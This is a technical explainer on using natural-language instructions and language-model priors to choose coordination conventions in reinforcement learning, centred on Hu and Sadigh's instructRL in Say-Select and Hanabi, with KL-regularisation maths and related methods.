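# Steering reinforcement learning agents with natural-language instructions

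## Why a reward alone does not settle the strategy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment (a card game, a warehouse, a road), receives a numerical reward for what happens, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever has earned more. The designer writes the reward and leaves the strategy to the learning process. This works for chess, where any winning strategy will do. It is a problem when several strategies earn exactly the same reward and the people who work with the agent need a particular one, because the reward contains no information about which one they need. A sentence in ordinary language can supply that information, and Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, used one as short as "I should select the same number as my partner".

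### The basic concepts

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. It takes the history τ, which is everything the agent has observed and done so far, and assigns a probability π(a | τ) to each available action a. The policies of a team's agents together form a joint policy.

The return is the total reward an agent collects over an episode, which is one play of the game from start to finish. Designers often give later rewards less weight by using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

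A Q-value, written Q(τ, a), is the expected return from taking action a at history τ and then following the policy. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best policy could play perfectly by always taking the action with the highest Q-value.

Q-learning estimates these values from experience. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate for the action just taken towards r + γ max Q(τ′, a′), the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one so that it keeps trying alternatives. A table can hold the estimates for a small game, but a large game needs a neural network.

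Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly. It calculates each action's advantage, which is Q(τ, a) minus the average return expected at τ, then makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. It also limits how much a large change to the policy can improve the training objective in a single update, so one lucky batch of games does little damage.

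A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which may be a whole word or a fragment of one. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a phrase gives the probability of the phrase. If the actions in a game have names, a language model can therefore assign a probability to each action, and these probabilities have the same form as a policy.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution π departs from another, p:

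KL(π‖p) = Σ π(a) log( π(a) / p(a) ), summed over all actions a.

Suppose an agent's policy π chooses between two actions with probabilities (0.9, 0.1), and the reference distribution p is (0.5, 0.5). The divergence of π from p is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Swapping the two distributions changes the divergence to about 0.51. It is zero when the distributions are identical, and infinite if π can take an action to which p gives zero probability.

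### Say-Select and its 120 solutions

Hu and Sadigh illustrate the problem with a simple game called Say-Select. Two players, Alice and Bob, have five balls in front of them. A random number of the balls carry a reward of +1 and the rest carry −1. Only Alice can see the current values. On her turn she says a number from 1 to 5, which is the only message she can send. Bob then picks up a ball or quits. If he picks one up, both players receive its value, and the ball goes back on the table with a value of −1. The game ends when Bob quits. Alice also sees Bob's previous move, while Bob sees only the last two numbers Alice said, which are enough for perfect play.

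Most people immediately see the same solution, in which Bob takes the ball whose number he hears and quits when Alice repeats a number. Alice can use a repeat to signal that Bob should stop because a ball becomes worth −1 once he takes it, so she has no reason to name it again while a good ball remains. If the good balls are 1 and 5, Alice says 1, then 5, then 5 again, and the pair finishes with two points.

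Alice and Bob can shuffle the meanings of the numbers using any one-to-one assignment σ of numbers to balls. Alice says σ(k) when she wants ball k, Bob inverts σ to recover k, and a repeated number still means stop. Bob picks up the same balls in the same order as before, so the return is identical. There are 5! = 120 such assignments, and hence at least 120 optimal joint policies. The actual number is larger because Bob can also let his choice depend on the last two numbers together.

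Hu and Sadigh ran ordinary Q-learning with two random seeds and got two different policies for Bob, both optimal and neither the obvious one. *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck* (2024), which uses a version of the game with exactly two good balls, also reports several optimal policies among its agents, whereas humans prefer to match 1 with 1 and 2 with 2. If Bob happens to take ball 4 after hearing 2 early in training and is rewarded, Alice's estimate for saying 2 when ball 4 is good goes up. She then says it more often, which raises Bob's estimate for taking ball 4 when he hears 2. The association starts by chance, and the reward would have strengthened any other in the same way.

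Each of these solutions is a convention, one of several equally good ways for partners to coordinate. A convention works only if all partners use it, as with driving on the left or on the right. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, describe conventions as regularities that give an action meaning beyond its direct effect. In game theory, each convention is also an equilibrium, a joint policy from which neither player can gain by deviating alone, and the problem of getting players to the same equilibrium is called equilibrium selection.

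The difficulty stays invisible as long as an agent only ever meets the partner it trained with. That test is self-play, and in Say-Select all 120 conventions pass it with a perfect score. Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs. If J(A, B) is the expected return when A plays Alice and B plays Bob, then the cross-play score of runs 1 and 2 is

½ [ J(A₁, B₂) + J(A₂, B₁) ].

Suppose Alice uses the obvious convention, but Bob takes every number to mean the next ball along. The good balls are again 1 and 5. Alice says 1, Bob picks up ball 2, and the pair loses a point. Ball 1 is still good, but if Alice says 1 again, Bob takes it as the stop signal and quits. The pair finishes with −1 instead of 2, even though each player would be flawless with a matching partner. Such mismatches are likely, because two runs that each settle on one of the 120 assignments at random have only a 1 in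 120 chance of agreeing completely. On average, one number out of five means the same ball to both, and in 44 of 120 cases none does.

When there are many runs, researchers put the score for each pair in a square table. They average the diagonal for self-play and the other cells for cross-play, and treat the gap between the two averages as a sign of arbitrary conventions. Runs of the same code with different seeds are in principle a weaker test than agents from independent teams. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* by varying the implementation too. They found almost no difference, with average scores of 4.89 within an implementation and 4.85 across implementations, but they tested only one algorithm in one game.

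Agents trained separately on the same reward can learn incompatible strategies, even in games that people play. Hanabi is a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, in which players see each other's cards but not their own and can give a limited number of hints. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) ran the same strong training algorithm several times. The resulting agents averaged 23.97 points when playing with themselves, but only 2.52 when paired with agents from other runs. For example, one agent would hint a colour to mean "discard your first card", while its partner would take the same hint to mean "play your second card".

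Some knowledge of the world doesn't seem to be enough for an agent to pick the sensible convention. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had language models play a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a light, and the other must guess the animal for +10 or −10. By giving up 5 points, the first player can remove the wall and show the animal, which guarantees a net 5 points. In one failed episode, Gemini 3 Pro used "light on" for cat, but GPT-5.2 guessed dog, calling that reading "the natural convention". Newer models have not reliably fixed this, as GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2 did.

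### Choosing a convention without language

The most direct remedy is to copy people who already share a convention. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) collected 101,096 two-player games of Hanabi from an online community and trained a network to predict each human move. They then improved the network with reinforcement learning, using a KL penalty to keep it close to the human imitation. This handles the choice of convention well if recorded games exist. All of these games came from players who draw on one shared body of strategies, so training an agent to play another way would require records of people who play that way. An instruction can specify the convention without such records if a person can put it into words and a model can interpret them.

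A second family of methods changes the learning rule so that separate training runs have no arbitrary choices to make. The goal is zero-shot coordination, which means succeeding with a new partner at the first meeting. Other-Play, introduced by Hu and colleagues in 2020, trains an agent with a copy of itself whose view of the game is randomly relabelled, for instance by permuting the card colours. Conventions that depend on the labels therefore fail during training. Suppose two strangers must pull the same one of ten levers, nine worth 1 point and one worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, so two strangers trained this way match about one time in nine. Agents trained with Other-Play settle on the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that relabelling cannot confuse with another. In Hanabi, Other-Play raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32, and a version with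 an additional training task reached 22.07.

Other-Play needs a list of the permissible relabellings in advance. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) removed that requirement. Its agent interprets every past action as if a fixed policy, usually a random one, had chosen it, but expects sensible play from then on. A hint of "green" then means that the card is green and can't be a private signal that it is playable. Once that policy and the strength of the agent's preference for better actions are set, the method has only one possible outcome, so independent runs should agree. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) got compatible runs from a simpler change, a large bonus for keeping the policy random during training. It also found games where a bonus large enough to make all runs agree produced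 a very poor policy.

All these rules need a good solution to remain once the arbitrary ones are gone, and sometimes none does. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two players who must pick the same card out of five. Other-Play stops them from settling on "always green" and leaves them with no way to choose. The paper's remedy lets each agent observe where its partner's attention is, which requires access to that attention. Say-Select has much the same problem. If all the numbers are interchangeable, Alice can convey only whether she has repeated herself. Off-belief learning does no better here, since Bob learns nothing about the balls from a random speaker's number. The obvious convention depends on the numeral 3 and the third ball sharing a label, and these methods disregard labels. They also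 assume a partner trained in a similar way. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) notes that such agents fail with partners who use specialised conventions, as experienced human players tend to.

The remaining approach prepares the agent for many different partners. Designers train a varied population of policies and then train a single agent to do well with all of them, as in Fictitious Co-Play, which Dizdarević and colleagues use as their baseline of this type. This approach needs a population that already includes something close to the human convention, and enough computing power to produce that population. Hu and Sadigh add that in coordination tasks, even an agent trained against every optimal Say-Select policy would have to spend many episodes finding out which one its human partner uses, while the human may be changing strategy to adapt to the agent. The agent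 does not need this search if it and the human agree on a sentence of instruction in advance.

People who have to work together usually agree in advance by talking. An instruction to select the same number, for example, directly picks out one of the 120 options, and the human partner can read it too. It leaves much unspecified, including when Bob should quit, so the agents still need the reward to learn the rest.

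An instruction can enter training in two places. In the first, a language model turns the instruction into a prior policy p, a fixed and fairly crude set of probabilities over actions, and training penalises the agent for departing from p. A regularisation weight λ sets how much reward the agent will give up to stay close to p. Hu and Sadigh's instructRL works this way, and in Say-Select it reached the obvious convention in all ten runs. This method requires a separate round of training for each instruction.

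The second route gives the agent the instruction as an input, along with its observations of the game, either as text or as an encoding of the text. This produces an instruction-conditioned policy, a single policy that behaves differently for different instructions. A new instruction no longer requires a new agent, but training must cover many instructions and include a signal that depends on whether the agent followed the one it received.

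## Turning an instruction into a prior policy

InstructRL has to turn an instruction such as "I should select the same number as my partner" into a probability for every action the agent could take at every point in the game. Hu and Sadigh get these probabilities from an existing language model, which they don't train any further. The quality of the prior policy therefore depends on how they describe the game to the model and what they do with its output.

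### From a sentence to a probability for each action

A person writes the instruction before training begins, and it stays fixed throughout. At each step of the game, a simple program describes the agent's observation in words. A list supplies a phrase for each action, such as "discard my card at position 'B'". A template combines these texts with the instruction into a prompt, which is the text the language model receives. The model's output yields a score f(a) for each action a, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

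p(a | τ) = exp(β f(a)) / Σ exp(β f(a′)), summed over all legal actions a′.

The scale β controls how strongly differences in score affect the probabilities. At β = 0 every legal action is equally probable, and a very large β puts nearly all the probability on the actions with the highest score. Softmax never gives a legal action zero probability, so the KL divergence from the prior stays finite.

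In Say-Select, only Bob has a prior. The program writes down the last number Alice said. Bob's action phrases are the digits "1" to "5" for the balls and "0" for quitting. If Alice has just said 3, the prompt is the instruction followed by "My partner selected 3. So I should select", and the model predicts the next digit.

In two-player Hanabi, each player holds five cards and can play one, discard one or give a hint. A hint names a colour or a rank (a number from 1 to 5) and identifies every card in the partner's hand that has it. Experienced players often use one type of hint for cards the partner should play and the other for cards the partner should save. Either type can mean "play", so a sentence can choose between two good conventions. Hu and Sadigh wrote one instruction for each. The colour version tells the agent to play the cards whose colour its partner names, and permits it to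 give a colour hint after any other move by the partner. The rank version swaps the words "color" and "rank".

The program for Hanabi describes only the partner's last action, such as discarding a card or naming the colour of certain cards. It labels positions in the hand with letters because a model might otherwise confuse the second card with a card of rank 2. The list contains 12 action phrases: five for playing a card, five for discarding one, one for hinting colour and one for hinting rank. Since all five colour hints share a phrase, the prior can favour hinting colour but can't favour red over blue. The agent has to learn from the reward which colour to hint.

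### Three ways to use the model's output

The most direct score is the likelihood of the action's text. For Say-Select, Hu and Sadigh gave the prompt to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and used its prediction loss on each of the six digits. Prediction loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, so reversing its sign gives a score that is higher for more likely digits. At β = 1, the softmax returns the model's probabilities for the digits, rescaled to add up to 1. If the model gives "3" a probability of 0.4 and each of the other five digits 0.04, the prior puts 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 0.67 on ball 3.

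Hu and Sadigh use this score only where the action phrases have the same form. Longer phrases have more token probabilities to multiply, so they tend to score lower whatever the instruction. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a three-token phrase scores 0.125 and a six-token phrase scores about 0.016. The digits in Say-Select avoid this problem, but Hanabi phrases such as "hint color to my partner" and "play my card at position 'A'" would not.

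GPT-J's prior doesn't help Bob decide when to quit. Hu and Sadigh attribute this to the model's size, but their prompt contains only Alice's latest number, so even a stronger model couldn't tell when she repeats one. Bob has to learn from the reward when to quit.

For Hanabi, each action gets its score from a separate yes/no question put to text-davinci-003, a commercial GPT-3.5 model from OpenAI. The prompt contains the instruction, the partner's last action and a question such as whether the agent should play its card at position A. The action scores 1 if "yes" is a more probable next token than "no", and 0 otherwise. The length of an action's phrase therefore no longer lowers its score.

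Suppose the partner has just told the agent that cards A and C are red, and all 20 possible actions are legal (five plays, five discards and ten hints). Under the colour instruction, playing A and playing C each get a "yes". With β = 1, the prior is

e / (2e + 18) ≈ 0.116 for each of these two actions, and
1 / (2e + 18) ≈ 0.043 for each of the other 18.

Without an instruction, each action would have a probability of 0.05, so the prior makes the instructed actions only somewhat more likely. An agent that followed only the prior would play one of the red cards just 23% of the time. Hu and Sadigh used β = 2 in the PPO version of their method, which gives each instructed action a probability of 0.225 and each other action 0.031. An action with a "yes" is always e^β times as probable as one with a "no", however many actions are legal. The total probability of the instructed behaviour, however,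 depends on how many actions share a phrase. When hinting colour gets a "yes", all five colour hints score 1, and their combined probability is 48% at β = 1. If no legal action gets a "yes", for instance because the instruction is to hint colour and the team has no hints left, the prior is uniform.

Hu and Sadigh deliberately discard the model's actual probabilities for "yes", although these contain more information. The prompt includes neither the rules of Hanabi nor most of the current position, so they see no use for fine distinctions and want only a rough push towards the right convention. They also want to keep the model's biases from influencing the agent. In one of their examples, the agent follows the rank instruction and its partner has hinted that cards A and C are 1s. The model gave "yes" a probability of 4% for playing card B and less than 0.01% for playing card E, although the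 partner had hinted neither. If the scores were the logarithms of these probabilities, B and E would differ by at least ln 400 ≈ 6, with no basis in the game. That is six times the difference between a "yes" and a "no" in the version they used.

Yan, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*, let the model write freely and then convert its text into a legal action. They use the resulting prior to speed up learning rather than to choose a convention. One of their test environments is ALFWorld, a collection of household tasks in text form with up to 50 legal actions at a time. The prompt describes the room and the task and lists the legal actions. A simple rule then projects whatever the model writes, o, onto a legal action a. If s is the description of the situation, the prior is

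p(a | s) = Σ P(a | o) P(o | s), summed over all texts o the model could write.

This sum is far too large to calculate, so they draw a few samples, usually five, and use the resulting actions in its place.

An example in the paper shows why the projection is necessary. The task is to put a phone on an armchair, and the agent can go to one of eight places, look around or check what it is carrying. Qwen-1.5 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, produced five texts. Three describe taking a CD from a table or opening a drawer, neither of which is legal at that point. The other two start with "look", which is legal, but continue with made-up game text.

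Free generation needs the same few samples whether there are ten legal actions or fifty, while the yes/no design needs a question for every action phrase. But with free generation, an action gets an estimated probability of zero if no sample matches it, even if it is the best one available.

Yan and colleagues also compared free generation with the likelihood of the action text. With the same Qwen model and no reinforcement learning, free generation won 19% of the games in which the agent has to pick up an object and put it somewhere, and the likelihood version won none. The formula may explain this more than the use of likelihood as a score does. As printed, it applies softmax to the probabilities themselves, whereas Hu and Sadigh use their logarithms. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so no action can be more than e times as probable as another. Even if the model were certain of the right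 action out of 50, the prior would give that action a probability of only e / (e + 49) ≈ 0.053. An agent playing from such a prior acts almost at random and would rarely finish a task with many steps. Hu and Sadigh's Hanabi prior is about as flat, but no agent has to play from it alone.

### How accurate the Hanabi priors were

Hanabi has few enough yes/no questions for Hu and Sadigh to ask them all in advance. Each question pairs a description of the partner's last action with one of 12 action phrases. The partner has either done nothing yet, at the start of the game, or has just made one of five discards, five plays or 310 hints. A hint combines one of 31 possible sets of cards with one of five colours or five ranks. There are therefore 321 descriptions and 3,852 questions per instruction, which matches the number Hu and Sadigh report.

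The researchers queried the language model before training and cached its answers, so the agent only had to look them up during training. The Q-learning version trains on 250,000 batches of 128 games each, so calling a commercial model at every move would have been impractical. The bill for the whole project was roughly US$200, including tuning the instructions and running additional studies.

The researchers checked the model's answers against a hand-written rule. For the colour instruction, the rule returns 1 for playing a card if the partner has just hinted its colour, 1 for hinting colour if the partner has done anything else, and 0 otherwise. The model's answers matched the rule on every question with the instructions from the main experiments, which put quotation marks around key words such as 'color' and 'play'. Without the quotation marks, the model made one error in 3,852 questions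 for each instruction. Its error on the colour instruction was to approve playing card D when the partner had hinted only card E.

The wording had a larger effect. In a simpler version, Hu and Sadigh replaced the second half of the colour instruction with "Otherwise, I should hint color to my partner." The model then made 113 errors with the colour instruction and 110 with the matching rank instruction, about 3% in each case. All 113 colour errors occurred in situations that fall under "otherwise", and 109 of them came after a rank hint. Hu and Sadigh don't break down the rank errors this way. In one example, the partner has hinted that cards A and D are 2s, and the model approves playing card A. The simpler wording never mentions rank hints, though a human reader would understand that "otherwise" includes them.

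By the hand-written rule, only 566 of the 3,852 answers should be "yes", so a model that always answered "no" would be wrong on just 15% of the questions. This makes the 3% error rate less impressive. The errors also occur where they could do the most damage, since an agent that plays cards after a rank hint is following the rank convention, which the colour instruction should exclude. Even so, agents trained with this faulty prior turned out almost the same as those trained with the correct one.

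Because the tuned instructions scored perfectly, a programmer could have written the three-part rule directly, saved the US$200 and obtained the same prior, and therefore the same agents. The main Hanabi experiments are good evidence about training with a prior of this kind, but weak evidence that a language model can interpret an instruction nobody has tuned for it. The simpler wording tests that more fairly, and the model interpreted it mostly correctly. The practical advantage of using a language model is that a person who can't program can change the convention by rewriting a sentence, provided someone has already written the descriptions and action phrases for the game.

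When the instruction isn't known in advance, the language model can write it as well as turn it into a prior. In *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck*, llama-2-70b-chat writes an instruction by comparing high-reward episodes with low-reward ones, then turns it into a prior using nearly the same Say-Select prompt as Hu and Sadigh. It writes a new instruction every 500 episodes, and the early ones can be wrong. One early instruction was for Bob to take ball 3 when he heard 2, while a later one was for him to copy Alice's number. Without the model, a programmer would have to translate each new instruction by hand during training.

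A language model can produce a helpful prior without being able to do the task itself. The same paper tested agents in mazes where the colour of some cells indicates the right direction. The language model alone solved none of the mazes within the time limit, even with the final instructions. Used as a prior, it helped a Q-learning agent learn new mazes with the same colour scheme more quickly.

### Longer histories and actions without names

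The Hanabi prior depends on a single past action, so it can't represent an instruction like "save any card I have hinted twice". Hu and Sadigh kept the description short because language models processed the whole observation poorly. That observation includes the partner's hand, all played and discarded cards, and earlier moves. They also wrote in 2023 that even the largest model could not play Hanabi at a human level.

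Models have improved since then. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested 17 of them on complete games with two to five players. The strongest averaged more than 15 points out of 25, compared with over 20 for experienced humans and specialised agents. The paper also found that models can track the game state in a working memory of their own. A current model could therefore probably handle a much fuller description than Hu and Sadigh used, but caching would become harder. Including the partner's last two actions instead of one would raise the number of questions from 3,852 to about 1.2 million.

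A more basic limit is that the method needs a phrase for each action. Hu and Sadigh give the example of a robot arm whose actions are continuous joint angles. No list of phrases could cover every angle, and an instruction would give a model little basis for scoring 31.4 degrees above or below 31.9.

*Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck* gets around this for a robot that has to lift a paper bag. A vision-language model receives a picture of the bag and an instruction such as "grasp the left side of the bag", and proposes 20 grip points. These points serve as the prior over a 100 × 100 grid of positions. The method resembles the free generation of Yan and colleagues, except that the model generates coordinates instead of sentences. It works because a grip can be specified as a point in the image, and a separate controller moves the arm.

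*LAMARL* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) has the language model write a program instead. A group of robots must spread out evenly inside a given shape, such as a letter of the alphabet, without colliding. Each robot senses only its surroundings, and its action is a two-component force. A person describes the task in ordinary language, and the model works through a series of guiding questions about the constraints and the basic skills the robots need. It then writes a prior policy in Python. The program adds up three forces, which pull a robot towards the shape, push it away from its neighbours and match its speed to theirs. Given an observation, it returns a specific action, a_prior. The language model also writes the reward function and reviews both pieces of code.

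Once the code exists, training needs no further calls to the language model, and the program can respond to any observation without a stored table of answers. A person can also read the code and correct it, which is often necessary because OpenAI's o1-preview produced usable functions in only 68.5% of 200 trials. The rate fell to 40% without the guiding questions and to 2.5% without ready-made functions for the model to call. Much of the success therefore came from people who already understood the task.

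In simulations with 30 robots, the prior made learning faster. For the letter R, the spacing of the robots settled after 720 training episodes with the prior and after 1,360 without it. Zhu and colleagues report an average efficiency improvement of 185.9% over all 26 letters, but this figure is the ratio of the two episode counts, so training was about 1.9 times as fast. For L and T, robots trained without the prior still collided after 4,000 episodes. The robots learned basic skills from the prior in these experiments, and the paper doesn't test whether an instruction could make them choose one of several equally good strategies.

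The robots do not have to copy the program exactly. Training selects the action a that maximises

Q − α(a − a_prior)²,

where α is a weight. A robot pays very little for a small departure from the program's action, but doubling the distance quadruples the penalty. This has the same effect as a prior that forms a bell curve around a_prior. The logarithm of a bell curve with standard deviation σ is a constant minus (a − a_prior)² / 2σ², so adding λ log p to the Q-value gives Zhu and colleagues' penalty with α = λ / 2σ².

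## Adding the prior to the learning objective

InstructRL trains the agent on the reward and the prior policy together. The agent looks for the policy π with the highest value of

J(π) − λ K(π).

J(π) is the expected return. K(π) is the expected sum, over all the agent's decisions in an episode, of the KL divergence between its action probabilities and those of the prior. The regularisation weight λ sets how much extra return is needed to offset each nat of divergence. At λ = 0.15, a policy whose K(π) is one nat higher needs 0.15 more expected return to compensate. At λ = 0 the prior has no influence, and at a very large λ the agent copies it.

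### The best policy for a single decision

Suppose the agent faces one decision and knows the Q-value of each action. It has to choose the probabilities π(a) that maximise

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) log( π(a) / p(a) ).

Q(a) equals λ log exp(Q(a)/λ), so the two sums combine into one:

λ Σ π(a) log( p(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / π(a) ).

The terms p(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) don't add up to 1. Dividing each of them by their sum, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

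π_λ(a) = p(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z.

The objective is then equal to

λ log Z − λ KL(π‖π_λ).

The first term is the same for every π. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π_λ, so π_λ is the unique best policy. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, uses the same identity to train language models and calls the solution "classical".

For any two actions a and b, Z cancels out of the odds:

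π_λ(a) / π_λ(b) = [ p(a) / p(b) ] × exp( (Q(a) − Q(b)) / λ ).

Raising an action's Q-value by λ therefore multiplies its odds by e ≈ 2.72. An action with zero probability under the prior stays at zero, however high its Q-value.

The formula also holds in a game with many decisions, provided the Q-values include the penalties the agent will incur later in the episode. The value of reaching a new history is then λ log Z at that history. Both versions of instructRL omit these later penalties, which makes them simpler and slightly changes what they optimise.

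### The reward as evidence

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by a likelihood, which measures how well each possibility fits the evidence, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The formula for π_λ has the same form, with exp(Q(a)/λ) as the likelihood. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, work this out for language models, where the "action" x is a whole text and the prior π₀ is the model before reinforcement learning. They let O = 1 mean that the model's behaviour is optimal. The rewards r(x) in their derivation are never positive, so they can define the probability of O = 1 given x as exp(r(x)). Bayes' rule then gives each text a posterior probability proportional to π₀(x) exp(r(x)), which is the regularised optimum at λ = 1. Training with the KL penalty brings the model closer to this posterior.

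Yan and colleagues apply the same reasoning to single actions and show how an agent can sample from the posterior without training a policy network. The agent draws k candidate actions from the language model, then picks one with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ). With one candidate, it follows the prior, and as k grows, its choices approach π_λ.

All of Say-Select's optimal conventions earn the same return, so in the Bayesian reading the reward is equally strong evidence for each of them, and the prior alone determines their relative odds. The reward is still strong evidence against joint policies in which Alice and Bob misunderstand each other.

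The Bayesian reading doesn't help to choose λ. A difference of 0.10 in return corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.95 at λ = 0.15 and 3.79 at λ = 0.075, and Bayes' rule gives no reason to prefer either ratio. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view currently offers little guidance on such settings.

They value the penalty mainly because it keeps a language model's output varied. Without it, the best policy would put all its probability on the texts with the highest reward. In a coordination game, such a collapse usually helps, since a partner can follow one consistent convention more easily than a random mixture of two. InstructQ, the Q-learning version of instructRL, therefore takes only the most probable action under π_λ, apart from random exploration.

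### From human games to written instructions

The penalty was already common in agents that learn from human play. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, used a KL penalty towards a policy that imitated human players. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that earlier methods of this kind mostly used the penalty to learn from fewer games and to guide exploration. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues used it to help their agent coordinate with people.

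In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of 34 supply centres. They give their orders simultaneously and need each other's support to make progress. The no-press version forbids negotiation, so players can signal only through their moves. A program that ignores human conventions will misread these signals.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) added the penalty to the search a program performs before each move. In chess and Go, the resulting programs predicted human moves better than imitation alone and played more strongly. In Diplomacy, the resulting program predicted human moves as accurately as imitation did and played much more strongly.

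Bakhtin and colleagues then built the method into reinforcement learning. Each player in their model maximises its expected reward minus λ KL(π‖τ), where τ is the policy learned from human games. The search repeatedly updates a player's policy to be proportional to

exp[ (Q + λ log τ) / (κ + λ) ],

where κ is a temperature that shrinks towards zero as the search continues. At κ = 0 this is τ exp(Q/λ), the same solution as before.

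Using a single λ forces a compromise between predicting people and playing well. The agent Diplodocus avoids this by modeling all players with a range of λ values, some high enough to produce typical human play, while choosing its own moves with a low λ. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, each game had one program and six anonymous people. Two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than all other participants who played more than two games.

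Hengyuan Hu worked on the 2021 search method and two years later developed instructRL with Dorsa Sadigh. They kept the penalty but replaced the human policy with a prior from a language model. This requires no human games, but the new prior is much cruder. Diplodocus stays close to a policy that can already play Diplomacy, while the Hanabi prior depends only on the partner's last action. An agent that stayed close to this prior throughout training would play badly, so its influence has to be weak or temporary.

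### InstructQ and instructPPO

InstructQ changes Q-learning in two places. When the agent acts, it usually takes the action with the largest

Q(τ, a) + λ log p(a | τ),

instead of the largest Q(τ, a) alone. When it learns, it moves its estimate for the action just taken towards

r + γ Q(τ′, a′), where a′ is the action with the largest Q(τ′, a) + λ log p(a | τ′).

The prior helps select the next action a′, but the learning target contains no penalty. Suppose a′ has a Q-value of 2.0 and a prior probability of 0.116. At λ = 0.15, the comparison between actions uses 2.0 + 0.15 × ln 0.116 ≈ 1.68, while the target still uses 2.0.

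The Q-values therefore remain estimates of the ordinary return the agent will get if it keeps using this selection rule. Lowering λ later changes which actions the agent selects, but not what its Q-values measure. However, the agent won't avoid situations where it will have to depart from the prior, because its estimates include no penalty for doing so.

The selection rule follows from the KL objective. A policy that takes action a with certainty has a divergence of −log p(a) from the prior, so its one-step objective is Q(a) + λ log p(a). InstructQ picks the deterministic policy that maximizes this objective, and that policy's action is also the most probable one under π_λ.

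With the yes/no scores from Hanabi, a "yes" always makes an action e^β times as probable as a "no", so the rule gives every action with a "yes" a bonus of λβ. The flatness of the Hanabi prior is therefore not a problem.

InstructPPO adds the penalty to the loss, which is the quantity that training minimises. The loss for each decision is

−log π(a | τ) A + λ KL(π‖p),

where A is the advantage of the action taken. The first term comes from ordinary PPO, and the second pulls all the probabilities towards the prior. Hu and Sadigh print the overall objective as the expected return *plus* λ KL(π‖p), which would reward the agent for departing from the instruction. This is evidently a slip, as the loss in the same paragraph has the right sign.

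PPO's return estimator still learns from the game's reward alone, so instructPPO also leaves later penalties out of its estimates. At each history, the two terms of the loss balance when π = π_λ for the current Q-values. InstructPPO therefore tends towards a policy that mixes actions, whereas instructQ always picks the top action except when exploring.

Hu and Sadigh mention an alternative that subtracts λ log(π(a)/p(a)) from the reward at every step. The return then includes these penalties, so the agent would learn to account for future penalties when choosing an action.

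### Lowering the weight during training

In Say-Select, Hu and Sadigh used λ = 0.25. For Hanabi they annealed the weight:

| | InstructQ | InstructPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of the prior, β | 1 | 2 |
| Initial λ | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Change every 50,000 batches | halved | reduced by 0.008 |
| Final λ | about 0.0094 | 0.01 |
| Length of training | 250,000 batches | 750,000 batches |

InstructPPO reaches λ = 0.01 after 250,000 batches and stays there for the remaining 500,000. Neither schedule removes the prior completely. Allowing for β, the advantage of a "yes" over a "no" falls from 0.15 to about 0.0094 in instructQ, and from 0.10 to 0.02 in instructPPO.

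The effect of annealing depends on whether following the instruction reduces return. Suppose one action follows the instruction and another doesn't, and the first action's log-prior probability is 1 higher, which is the gap between a "yes" and a "no" in instructQ. Suppose also that the second action is worth 0.10 more.

At λ = 0.15, the instructed action has a bonus of 0.15, which is more than 0.10, so the greedy rule of instructQ follows the instruction. The soft optimum π_λ gives the instructed action odds of

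exp(1 − 0.10/0.15) = exp(0.333) ≈ 1.40,

which is a probability of 58%. After λ has halved to 0.075, the bonus is smaller than 0.10 and the greedy rule switches to the disobedient action. The odds under the soft optimum are now exp(1 − 0.10/0.075) ≈ 0.72, or 42%.

The table continues this example over the whole instructQ schedule, and compares it with the case in which both actions have the same Q-value.

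| Batches | λ | Greedy choice if disobeying gains 0.10 | Soft optimum obeys if disobeying gains 0.10 | Soft optimum obeys if Q-values are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50,000 | 0.15 | obey | 58% | 73% |
| 50,000–100,000 | 0.075 | disobey | 42% | 73% |
| 100,000–150,000 | 0.0375 | disobey | 16% | 73% |
| 150,000–200,000 | 0.0188 | disobey | 1% | 73% |
| 200,000–250,000 | 0.0094 | disobey | below 0.01% | 73% |

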